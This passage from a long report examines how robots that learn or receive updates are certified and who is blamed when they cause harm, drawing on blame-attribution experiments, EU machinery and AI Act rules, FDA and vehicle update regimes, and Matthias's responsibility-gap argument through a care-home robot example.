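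Two of the experts said that certifiers check whether the maker's evidence meets the relevant standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. Certifiers can usually assume the evidence is correct for ordinary products. But an explanation of a learned model may be wrong even if the maker is honest, so somebody has to take responsibility for checking how the maker produced the explanation.

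Another expert pointed out that learned models undermine two assumptions behind software testing: that a test result for one input is evidence about similar inputs, and that a competent programmer won't produce completely unpredictable errors. If neither holds, an assessor learns less from repeating the old tests on a retrained robot. These remarks came from one or two people, and Fresz and colleagues recruited everyone from their own networks, so the remarks are better read as informed warnings than as the general view of certifiers.

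### Where engineering practice fits continuous certification

One respondent to the survey by Weyns and colleagues described testing a system extensively, then gradually reducing human supervision once it was live. This is close to the dynamic certification proposed by Bakirtzis and colleagues, except that the company apparently judges its own evidence. The experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues wanted clear requirements with specific measures, which the dynamic certification proposal still lacks.

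Other parts of the proposals fit practice less well. If even a carmaker can't inspect its supplier's model, the regulator that London and Danks propose would need the power to demand data from suppliers too.

Engineers also disagree with leaving safety entirely to a fixed layer around a learned model. One person told Heyn and colleagues that this makes safety depend on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both. The objection is much stronger for recognising people than for simple limits on speed or force.

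ENTRUST, which repeats a mathematical check whenever an underwater vehicle changes its settings, also looks unusual compared with the survey answers. Danny Weyns helped develop the method, so hostility to verification probably doesn't explain why it received only three mentions. More plausibly, most companies lack the kind of model it requires, or find testing cheaper. Monthly certification based on test reports would suit their habits better, but more frequent reports would add little assurance if certifiers don't check whether they are correct.

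The three studies questioned technical specialists. Under a scheme such as ARC, nurses and care-home managers would have to notice changes, record interventions and authorise tasks. They may see other obstacles, such as having no time to fill in the log.

### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three online studies with about 2,500 people in the United States. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2020. The studies used stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian, and either driver can be a person or software. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they did not differ significantly.

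If only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed software and people almost equally, at 84 and 87. The result was different if the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Software | 78 | 53 |
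| Software | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Software | Software | 68 | 69 |

When software and a person shared control, the software received less blame than the person, whichever of them was driving. Participants had rated the two as equally competent, so low expectations of the software don't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in the third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The finding therefore applies to clear mistakes and may not extend to harder choices.

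A similar pattern in a care home would be unfair to staff. Suppose a software update makes the robot take corners too tightly, and it knocks over a resident while a carer is supervising. People might blame the carer more than the robot or its maker, even though nobody had told her that its behaviour had changed. The experiments didn't include such a case, because their stories mentioned no software changes.

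Results differ when the person isn't sharing control in this way. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies, with 628 people, in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared identical accidents involving an automated car or a human driver, and participants blamed the automated car more in five of six scenarios.

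An experiment on factory accidents seems to contradict Awad and colleagues' results. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes the experiment, in which 164 participants usually blamed a worker who was operating a robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the worker was only monitoring it. Whom people blame may depend on whether the person monitoring also made an obvious mistake, as in Awad and colleagues' car stories.

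### Whether learning or teaching moves the blame

A survey of 799 students at a Swiss university in December 2018 tested most directly whether a machine's ability to learn changes whom people blame. The students read four cases, including a train derailment and a hospital's failure to prioritise a patient correctly, and ticked everyone they considered criminally responsible. In some versions a machine had full control. Other versions added that the machine was self-learning, for example that a train's autopilot had developed further using data it had collected itself.

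When the technology only assisted, 80.5% of students held the user responsible, compared with 26.8% when the machine had control. Giving the machine the ability to learn had smaller effects. The share who blamed the programmer fell from 23.0% to 14.4%, and the share who blamed the software company fell from 48.4% to 43.7%. Blame for the organisation using the machine and for the individual user rose slightly. Blame for the machine stayed low and did not change significantly. The share who blamed nobody rose from 10.1% to 12.2%, which could be due to chance.

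The students therefore blamed the machine's makers somewhat less when it could learn, but they did not blame the machine more. This is only one survey of young students, conducted before the recent growth in AI, and the researchers thought some answers about the self-learning cases might have been arbitrary. The students were judging criminal responsibility, and they might have assigned moral blame differently.

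Teaching by an owner probably has a different effect. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (McManus and Rutchick, 2019) compared ordinary drivers with owners of self-driving cars in fatal crashes. Participants blamed the owner less when the car was in control, unless the owner had programmed it himself. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) found a related pattern for cars and robot soldiers. Blame shifted to others when the user was less involved in the programming or unaware of it.

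People program a car deliberately, but a resident who shows a robot where to put her tea may not realise that she is changing its future behaviour. People would therefore probably blame her less than someone who had knowingly changed the robot's settings. They would probably also blame the care home less if the maker had changed the robot in an overnight update, provided that they knew about the update. Both predictions are inferences from experiments about programming before an accident, not measured results.

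People can blame owners who had no control over an accident. In seven experiments reported in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, 2,668 people judged accidents that injured a pedestrian. They held the owner of a fully automated car and a passenger in a robotaxi more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although none of the three was driving. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than its owner. However, they judged the property and its owner together, which may have encouraged comparison.

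Labelling a system "AI" also affects how people assign responsibility. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared two kinds of warning system in cars. Participants gave part of the responsibility to the AI system but not to the mechanical one, even though they regarded both as mere tools.

### Why blame ratings don't settle who is responsible

People may divide blame differently even when the facts of an accident are the same. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each participant divided fault among the victim, the user, the company offering the AI and the AI system. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system.

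The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked people to divide the blame again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where people had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers measured the shift, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. People had learned nothing new about what the victim had done. These cases involved generative AI, not robots, but a resident who stepped into a robot's path could plausibly receive extra blame in the same way.

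*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a story made people see the user as less of a cause but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Leaving out the developer may therefore make the user look more responsible.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested how people in the United States, Japan and Germany assign blame in military scenarios. Participants held AI systems responsible and blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans. These results show that people look for someone to blame, but they could be blaming a person who had no control or a machine that can't be responsible. Their willingness to blame therefore doesn't disprove a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

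Who should be held responsible for the care-home robot depends on who could have foreseen the change, who could have prevented it and who had agreed to supervise it. Blame ratings can't establish those facts, but they can show which descriptions are likely to mislead people. If the Swiss result holds more widely, a maker that calls its robot "self-learning" may escape some blame for a bad update, even though its own engineers chose the training data and released the new version.

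## What the law requires when an approved system changes

A maker's description of its robot's learning can also determine which legal checks the robot has to pass. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Rules for other AI systems, medical devices and vehicles depend more on whether the maker planned a change and what the original approval covered. Legal texts set out what companies have to do, but they aren't evidence that companies comply. Most of the Machinery Regulation doesn't apply yet, so no court has settled what it means for a robot that learns.

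### Machines that need an outside assessor

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) replaces a directive from 2006 and covers most machines with powered moving parts, which would include the care-home robot. It excludes cars, aircraft and many household appliances, so a version of the robot sold to private households might come under different rules.

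Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task, must assess the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I. Two of the six concern systems that learn. One covers separately sold safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

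Both categories cover only systems that perform a safety function, meaning that they put a protective measure into effect. Detecting a person and stopping 50 centimetres short of them is a safety function, but gripping a cup is not, even though a clumsy grip could scald someone. A notified body might therefore examine the care-home robot's person detector, while the maker would assess the learned movements of its arms.

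The rules for later changes depend on the procedure the maker has chosen. Under type examination, the notified body certifies one design, and the maker must report any change that could affect compliance and get further approval. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and audits how the maker designs, builds and tests its machines. Full quality assurance suits monthly releases much better, but the body then looks mainly at procedures and may never examine a particular version.

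### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could be read broadly to cover any behaviour produced by machine learning, even if the maker froze the model before sale, or narrowly to cover only machines that keep changing themselves in use.

The difference matters for the care-home robot's person detector, which the maker retrains every month but which doesn't learn on the robot. On the broad reading, a notified body must assess the detector. On the narrow reading, it may count only as a device for detecting people, which falls under Part B of the same annex. Makers can assess Part B devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards (technical standards recognised under EU law) that cover all the relevant requirements.

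The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. The Regulation refers to the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over a machine's life and to a machine's "learning phase", which both suggest change after sale. It also lists software that ensures safety functions as a separate category from self-evolving safety components, and a frozen model could fall into that software category.

The purpose of Part A supports the broad reading. The European Commission, which can amend the list, must put a category of seriously risky machinery in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both problems also affect a frozen detector. The engineers Heyn and colleagues interviewed struggled to specify training data and monitors for learned perception, whether or not the model kept learning.

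Neither reading works well for a model that changes often but not by itself. The robots in the experiment by Wang and colleagues received their policies from a central server, but their behaviour changed far faster than that of many machines that learn on their own. Under the narrow reading, a maker might avoid assessment by a notified body just by moving the learning off the robot.

The classification also matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), an AI system in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product or component needs a third-party assessment. A detector that does not need assessment by a notified body could therefore also be exempt from the requirements for high-risk AI.

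The Commission can move a category from one part of the annex to the other after weighing, among other things, at least four years of accident data. These data probably won't show whether a move is justified, because accident reports seldom record whether a machine's behaviour had changed since installation.

### Duties for machines that learn

Several of the safety requirements in Annex III apply to all machinery with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, not just to its safety functions.

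| Duty | Example for the care-home robot | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards from the machine's intended evolution before sale | Residents will teach it new places to put cups | The duty covers only hazards that are foreseeable at that time |
| Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | It stays out of the kitchen and carries only trays and walking frames | The maker decides how broadly to define the task |
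| Prevent changes to settings or rules that could be hazardous, including during learning | Staff can't set a corridor speed above the safe limit | Someone has to know which learned habits are hazardous |
| Make correction possible at all times | The maker or staff can undo a bad habit | The text doesn't state how quickly, or whether stopping the robot is enough |
| Keep data on safety-related decisions for one year | It records when the detector reported a person | The duty covers only software-based safety systems |
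| Log versions of safety software for five years after upload | An inspector can see that version 4.3 arrived in March | A log identifies a version but doesn't preserve a copy of it |

Whether the robot may deliver tea to the windowsill depends on how the maker has defined its task. If the task is "deliver drinks to the table", the resident has taught the robot to do something outside its permitted task. If it is "deliver drinks to any stable surface within reach", the habit is allowed. Makers therefore have a reason to define tasks broadly. The duty to assess risks limits this to some extent, because a broader task brings more hazards that the maker has to deal with before sale.

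Limits on a robot's location, speed and force are the easiest to guarantee, since a fixed safety layer can enforce them whatever the robot learns. The ban on hazardous changes is much harder to satisfy for habits such as cutting corners closely, which is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous near someone with a walking frame. Annex III's requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A maker could argue that no known method rules out every dangerous habit.

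Correction may also be harder than it sounds. Stopping the robot is simple, but rolling back to an earlier version can fail, as it sometimes did in simulated upgrades by Qin and colleagues.

With monthly releases, the five-year log would cover about 60 versions, while the decision data would cover only about the last 12. If a family complained after 18 months, an inspector could learn which safety software was running but not what the detector had registered. If the robot had gradually learned tighter turns, the Regulation might not require any record of the change, because route planning isn't necessarily a safety function. Another provision partly fills this gap by requiring the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. That should include the manager's new speed setting, but it is less clear whether it includes learned behaviour stored in a model's weights.

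The maker must keep the decision data and version logs solely to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision doesn't give residents or care homes access to these records, and liability law governs their access in a compensation claim. Robots that makers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on the market, so some homes may use robots without such logs for years.

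### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act covers later changes under the term "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if it takes place after sale, was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

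Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, a change in the system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider, usually the company that developed the system, determined it in advance, included it in the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE points out that the learning still has to stay within the limits of that risk assessment.

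When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, the Blue Guide, lets the maker leave out tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This is close to the reuse of evidence that Littlewood and colleagues studied, but the Blue Guide gives no way to calculate how much the old evidence should count. With a retrained model, it may also be hard to tell which aspects are unaffected.

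The exception gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes broadly, and Article 43(4) doesn't specify how precise a plan has to be. One company's documents might describe monthly retraining of a person detector that must keep recognising at least 999 of every 1,000 people, a requirement an assessor can check. Another company's might mention only "periodic improvements from operational data", which could cover almost anything.

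CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with software that ranks job applicants. An employer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or change the weight of each criterion through the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE treats each case as open, because the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated and how much the risks change. The settings example matters for robots because changing a setting can alter the risk without changing the code or the training data.

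The law is also unclear about tests on real users. If a robot maker sent a new version to ten homes and compared it with the old one in ten others, this could count as research on an unreleased product or as deployment of a modified one. The AI Act exempts research before sale but not tests in real-world conditions, which have their own rules for high-risk systems. CERRE notes that the classification could decide whether a new conformity assessment is necessary. A staged release is safer than updating every robot at once, so it would be unfortunate if the rules made staged releases more burdensome.

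A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the legal duties. The original provider then has to cooperate, for instance by supplying information for the new assessment. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifying company to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider may not know it has to cooperate.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The draft guidance published in May, which was due by 2 February, covers only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission has also issued guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely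 Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). CERRE recommends the draft of that guidance as a model because it works through examples of software updates, checking each for risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate.

### A planned update that harms another system

CERRE's most instructive example is an invented hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of dying or having major complications after surgery.
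- **System B** suggests how much anaesthetic to give, with more caution for patients that A rates as high-risk.
- **System C** watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter limits for those that A rates as high-risk.
- **System D** helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's results.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this kind of update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C were tested with the old scores, and C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

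For example, suppose A rates everyone with a predicted risk above 5% as high-risk, and the old version gave 6% for an elderly man whose true risk was 4%. System C therefore raised an alarm whenever his blood oxygen fell below 94%. The new version correctly gives 4%, so he moves to the ordinary group, where the alarm sounds only below 90%. If C's vendor chose the 90% limit using a group with few elderly patients, correcting A's error may make the alarm come too late for him.

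Each vendor could comply with the law in this case while the hospital as a whole became less safe. A care home could face the same problem if its robot reported possible falls to a separate nurse-call system. If an update made the robot report fewer false falls, the nurse-call system might also give real falls a lower priority, because it had learned from data with several reports per fall.

The Machinery Regulation covers part of this problem. It requires a maker's risk assessment to include hazards from machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole. The robot and the nurse-call system may not count as such machines, because they were bought separately and connected by the home.

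CERRE recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, because makers might otherwise delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. Its paper received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach. CERRE states that the work is academically independent and that the members aren't responsible for its content. The argument is reasonable, since an old version with a known fault can be more dangerous than a new one that still needs checking.

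CERRE also suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such checks would be a legal response to bio-creep. The proposal isn't law, and CERRE says its benefits have to be weighed against the extra work for companies.

### How the 2026 omnibus moved machinery to sector rules

The care-home robot would at first have been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products for which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. Those articles don't include Article 43(4), which contains the exception for planned learning.

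Machinery makers will still have to meet requirements that match those for high-risk AI, because the Commission must add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must do so through a delegated act, a type of law that the Commission adopts and Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products take effect.

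Machine builders' associations, including Germany's VDMA, had campaigned for a sector-based approach so that their members wouldn't have to deal with two overlapping sets of rules. Under this approach, a maker will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The European Trade Union Confederation has criticised the omnibus, saying it weakens protection for workers.

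EUROGIP takes a position between the two. It says the legislators' stated aim was to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but the result will depend on what the delegated act contains. The unions' concern has some basis in the text. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, but the list omits Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Carers who supervise a learning robot could therefore lose a right to be told about it, unless other law provides one.

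The industry's argument is strongest on duplication, because two definitions of the same safety component and two sets of paperwork wouldn't in themselves make a robot safer. But if the delegated act that moves the AI Act's detailed requirements into the Machinery Regulation is late, neither law will apply those requirements to machinery in the meantime. The basic duties in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation would still apply.

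Delay is quite possible, since the standards for high-risk AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until there are AI standards for machinery, makers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance, but the standards bodies had published only one of these, on quality management, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. The explanatory text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes systems intended only for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficient service. A system that reminds residents to drink would probably be excluded. However, the final definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, so the software that handles hot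 tea might qualify even though its purpose is convenience.

### Two definitions of substantial modification

The AI Act's definition no longer applies directly to machinery, so the Machinery Regulation's definition determines when the care-home robot needs a new assessment. CERRE describes the two definitions as similar, but they could give different results for a robot that learns.

| Question | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
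|---|---|---|
| Who must have planned the change for it to be exempt? | The provider, in the first conformity assessment | The manufacturer, with no stated time or document |
| What effect must an unplanned change have? | It affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose | It affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing a risk |
| Is anything else necessary? | No | The change must call for certain new protective measures |
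| What about learning after sale? | Exempt if predetermined and documented | No separate exception, but the risk assessment must cover intended evolution |

The third row covers two kinds of protective measure: guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, and measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. These categories make sense for a robot that might need a wider base after someone fits a heavier arm, but they fit learned behaviour poorly. If retraining makes the robot worse at recognising walking frames, the remedy is probably better training data, and no guard or wider base would help. The change might therefore not count as substantial, even though it increased the risk.

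The first row is just as important, and its effect depends on when the maker must have planned the change. A maker plans its own monthly releases, so if planning them at any time is enough, no release from the maker could be a substantial modification, however much it changed the robot. A stricter interpretation would require the maker to have foreseen the change when it first assessed the machine. This fits the purpose of the rule better, but the definition doesn't state it.

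An update that falls outside this definition is still subject to some controls. The maker must ensure that the robots it sells meet Annex III, a notified body that certified the detector may have to approve changes to it, and national authorities can act against dangerous machines. But only the maker would check the robot's ordinary movements under a new version before residents encounter it.

The delegated act might bring back some of the AI Act's approach. The requirements that the Commission has to carry over include Article 13, which says a provider's instructions must describe any changes that the provider determined at the first assessment. If the Commission keeps that wording, care homes would at least receive a list of planned changes. The Commission could also explain what "self-evolving" means.

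### Approving a plan for changes to medical devices

In the United States, a maker of medical devices can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. Congress gave these predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software two years later. The guidance describes three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the maker intends to change
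- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

If an update follows the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one. The FDA expects the plan to cover specific changes that the maker can test, and the device has to keep its intended use.

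The care-home robot probably isn't a medical device, because it carries trays and doesn't treat anyone, but a robot that lifted patients could be. The maker of a lifting robot might propose a plan to retrain its person detector every month and release a new version only if it recognised everyone in 3,000 fresh encounters. The plan would also specify what to do if a version failed, such as keeping the previous one in use. An assessor could judge all of this before the first update, which isn't possible with a promise of "periodic improvements".

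The guidance allows for automatic updates and for versions adapted to a particular hospital. It could therefore cover some learning during use and some adaptation to a site, if the maker can describe and test the changes in advance. It is much less suitable for a robot that residents can teach almost anything.

US law also offers some protection against bio-creep. A company that seeks approval for a device by comparing it with an earlier one must use the version of the earlier device that the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under a plan. This prevents each product from becoming a slightly lower benchmark for the next. Within a single plan, however, performance can still decline in the way that Jean Feng and colleagues described if the protocol compares each update only with its predecessor.

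Evidence on how widely makers use the plans is limited. The FDA authorised an early plan in February 2020, for software that guides users through a heart ultrasound. By the end of 2024, the agency's public list had more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them without a plan. Roughly half of those devices reached the market before Congress acted, so the list isn't good evidence that makers dislike the plans. But experience with this form of approval is still short, and the number of approved plans wouldn't measure how many updates companies had released under them or how those updates had performed.

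### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs how carmakers update the software in vehicles already on the road. In the EU it has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certified software update management system, meaning a set of procedures for recording, testing and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years.

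Before each update, the carmaker must determine whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as braking or steering. If it does, the approval authority may have to extend the approval or issue a new one. Identification numbers link the approved functions to the software that controls them, so an inspector can check whether a car is running an approved version. The carmaker must also tell the user about the update. If installation fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

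These rules work well when engineers can say which approved function an update touches. That is harder when driving behavior is learned. In Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, a change to the cars' predictions affected how they behaved around school buses. A carmaker could follow every step for recording and installing such an update and still miss the problem. Regulation 156 didn't apply to Waymo, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and no federal agency approves updates beforehand.

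The UN framework for automated driving adopted in June 2026 addresses the problem more directly because it concerns the behaviour of the whole driving system. Its safety case and monitoring after deployment should help a manufacturer judge an update by how the car drives as well as by which component changed. The safety case helps with this only if the manufacturer revises it along with the software.

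Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle's self-driving feature for particular locations and circumstances, and a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The vehicle must continue to meet the self-driving test, which requires it to drive safely and legally without human control. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

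This resembles the (use, context) pairs of dynamic certification, since the government could withdraw permission for motorways and keep it for city streets. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so it hasn't yet shown how quickly it would narrow an authorisation after a bad update. The Act permits released updates if the vehicle still passes the test. How the company proves this for each new model will depend on detailed regulations.

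### Aviation and models that keep learning

Aviation authorities draw the clearest line between retraining and in-use learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. That year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published machine-learning guidance that covers models trained before approval but not those that continue to learn in flight.

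An aircraft maker can still retrain a fixed model, but under ordinary European rules the new version is a change to the aircraft's design. Changes with no appreciable effect on airworthiness follow a simpler procedure, and the others need fuller approval. An assessor therefore has a definite version to examine each time, but releasing a new model every month this way would be slow.

The guidance provides no route to approval for systems that learn in flight, which is understandable given NASA's mixed results with the F-15. But the line between systems that learn and those that don't is not entirely clear, because a machine can change its behaviour dangerously without learning in the modern sense, as the X-15 accident showed.

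The 2026 omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain rules for AI safety components in aircraft. As with machinery, aviation's own law remains the main framework. The exclusion of in-flight learning therefore comes from aviation guidance, not the AI Act, which permits continued learning if the provider has planned it.

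### What the care-home robot may do under each set of rules

Only the Machinery Regulation is likely to apply to the robot as a whole. The other rules show how different regulators might treat the same changes.

| Rules | Released updates, including fleet retraining | In-use learning | Site adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Permitted; changes to a certified safety function may need a notified body's approval | Permitted within the defined task and movement space, if hazardous changes are impossible | Permitted if it can't create a hazard |
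| AI Act, for high-risk systems other than machinery | No new assessment if the first one planned the change | Permitted within predetermined limits | A substantial modification makes the modifier the provider |
| FDA change plan | Permitted if the plan covers the update and it passes the tests | Possible if the plan covers automatic changes | Possible if the plan covers local versions |
| UN Regulation 156 | Permitted; some updates need a new or extended approval | Not specifically addressed | Not specifically addressed |
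| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Permitted while the vehicle still passes the self-driving test | The same test applies, but the method of proof is unsettled | Not specifically addressed |
| Aviation guidance | Permitted as a design change, with approval suited to its importance | Not covered | Needs approval as a design change |

The main uncertainty about the monthly release is whether a notified body has to examine the frozen person detector. The rest of the release can probably go ahead on the maker's own assessment. The maker could reduce the uncertainty by writing a change plan like those for medical devices, even though the Machinery Regulation doesn't require one. The plan would be evidence that the maker had planned each update before the first sale, which would help if a court adopts the stricter interpretation of "planned".

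The manager's settings cause few legal problems if the maker has limited them to a safe range. But if a home retrained the model with its own recordings, and this counted as a substantial modification, the home would take on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new risk assessment and conformity assessment. Few care homes could carry out these assessments. Because the definition of a substantial modification depends on guards, stability and strength, a home might also change the robot's behaviour considerably without becoming its manufacturer. The original maker could then say that it had never tested the altered model.

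The law gives the least guidance when the robot stays the same and the home changes. New carpet, a different night routine or an upstairs corridor full of residents with dementia doesn't modify the machine by physical or digital means. The maker has to consider foreseeable conditions and misuse before sale, and the instructions may exclude certain floors or require staff to be nearby. After the sale, someone at the home has to notice when conditions no longer match those instructions. The home's duties to its staff and residents may require it to check, but these changes don't trigger a new conformity assessment.

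## Philosophical arguments about responsibility for learned behaviour

A maker can follow every legal rule on updates and still sell a robot that later learns to do something harmful. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that in some such cases it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument is about fairness, so a law that makes companies pay for harm even when they are not at fault would not answer it.

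### Matthias's argument

With an ordinary machine, Matthias says, the operating manual determines how responsibility is divided between the operator and the manufacturer. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. A machine that learns in use can behave in ways its manual doesn't describe without being defective, and then neither the operator nor the manufacturer seems to be responsible.

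His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker and its operator can't predict or control some of what it does.
3. Nobody else meets these conditions either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those acts.

Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own gait. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around the flat it runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. More careful programming wouldn't remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias also thinks that society can't simply refuse such machines, since tasks like running sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey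 tower are too complex and changeable for a fixed program.

### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of harm

Suppose the care-home robot learns to cut the corner by the lounge and knocks over a resident who is stepping out. Although nobody could have predicted that particular collision, the maker could have predicted that a robot that adjusts its own routes would sometimes pass too close to someone. Blame usually requires only that the general risk was foreseeable. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though he couldn't have known which child he would hit or when.

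Matthias briefly considers this reply and rejects it, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing when the harm will come. If the maker knows that its robots knock into someone once in 10,000 hours, it can expect a hundred robots, each working 20 hours a day, to do so every five days, or 73 times a year. It can't then plausibly call the next collision unforeseeable.

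This reply has a limit, because every harm is foreseeable if the description is broad enough. "Something may go wrong" is true of any machine and doesn't help anyone prevent harm. Foresight supports blame only when it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a maker who foresees that the robot may pass too close to people can limit its speed at blind corners. But suppose the robot learns that residents finish their drinks sooner if it waits in the doorway, and this frightens a woman with dementia so much that she stops leaving her room. A careful maker might well have missed that. Matthias's argument is much stronger for harms like this, which are probably far fewer than the acts that nobody predicted.

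The premise about control has a similar weakness. The maker had no control over the robot at the moment of the collision, but it could earlier have capped the robot's speed at corners with a fixed safety layer, stored learned routes separately so that staff could delete them, or sold a robot that doesn't learn in use. Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines may hold for the lifts, but a robot with frozen software can carry trays.

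Matthias's argument also applies less well to the monthly retraining, because the maker can test each version before release. He would reply that engineers can't predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights and have to infer it from tests. The maker's knowledge is therefore incomplete, but the maker chose the tests and approved the release, so it can't easily deny responsibility for the result.

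### The four gaps

Matthias mainly discusses blame, which is one form of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four forms, each with its own gap.

| Form of responsibility | The gap in a care home | What adaptation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: deserving blame for a wrong | A resident is hurt, and everyone has a good excuse | New behaviour gives both the maker and the home a new excuse |
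| Moral accountability: explaining one's actions to others | A carer can't tell a daughter why the robot entered her mother's room | An explanation that was correct last month may now be wrong |
| Public accountability: public bodies explaining their actions to citizens | A council that runs the home has to rely on the maker's account | An inspector may be asking about a version that no longer runs |
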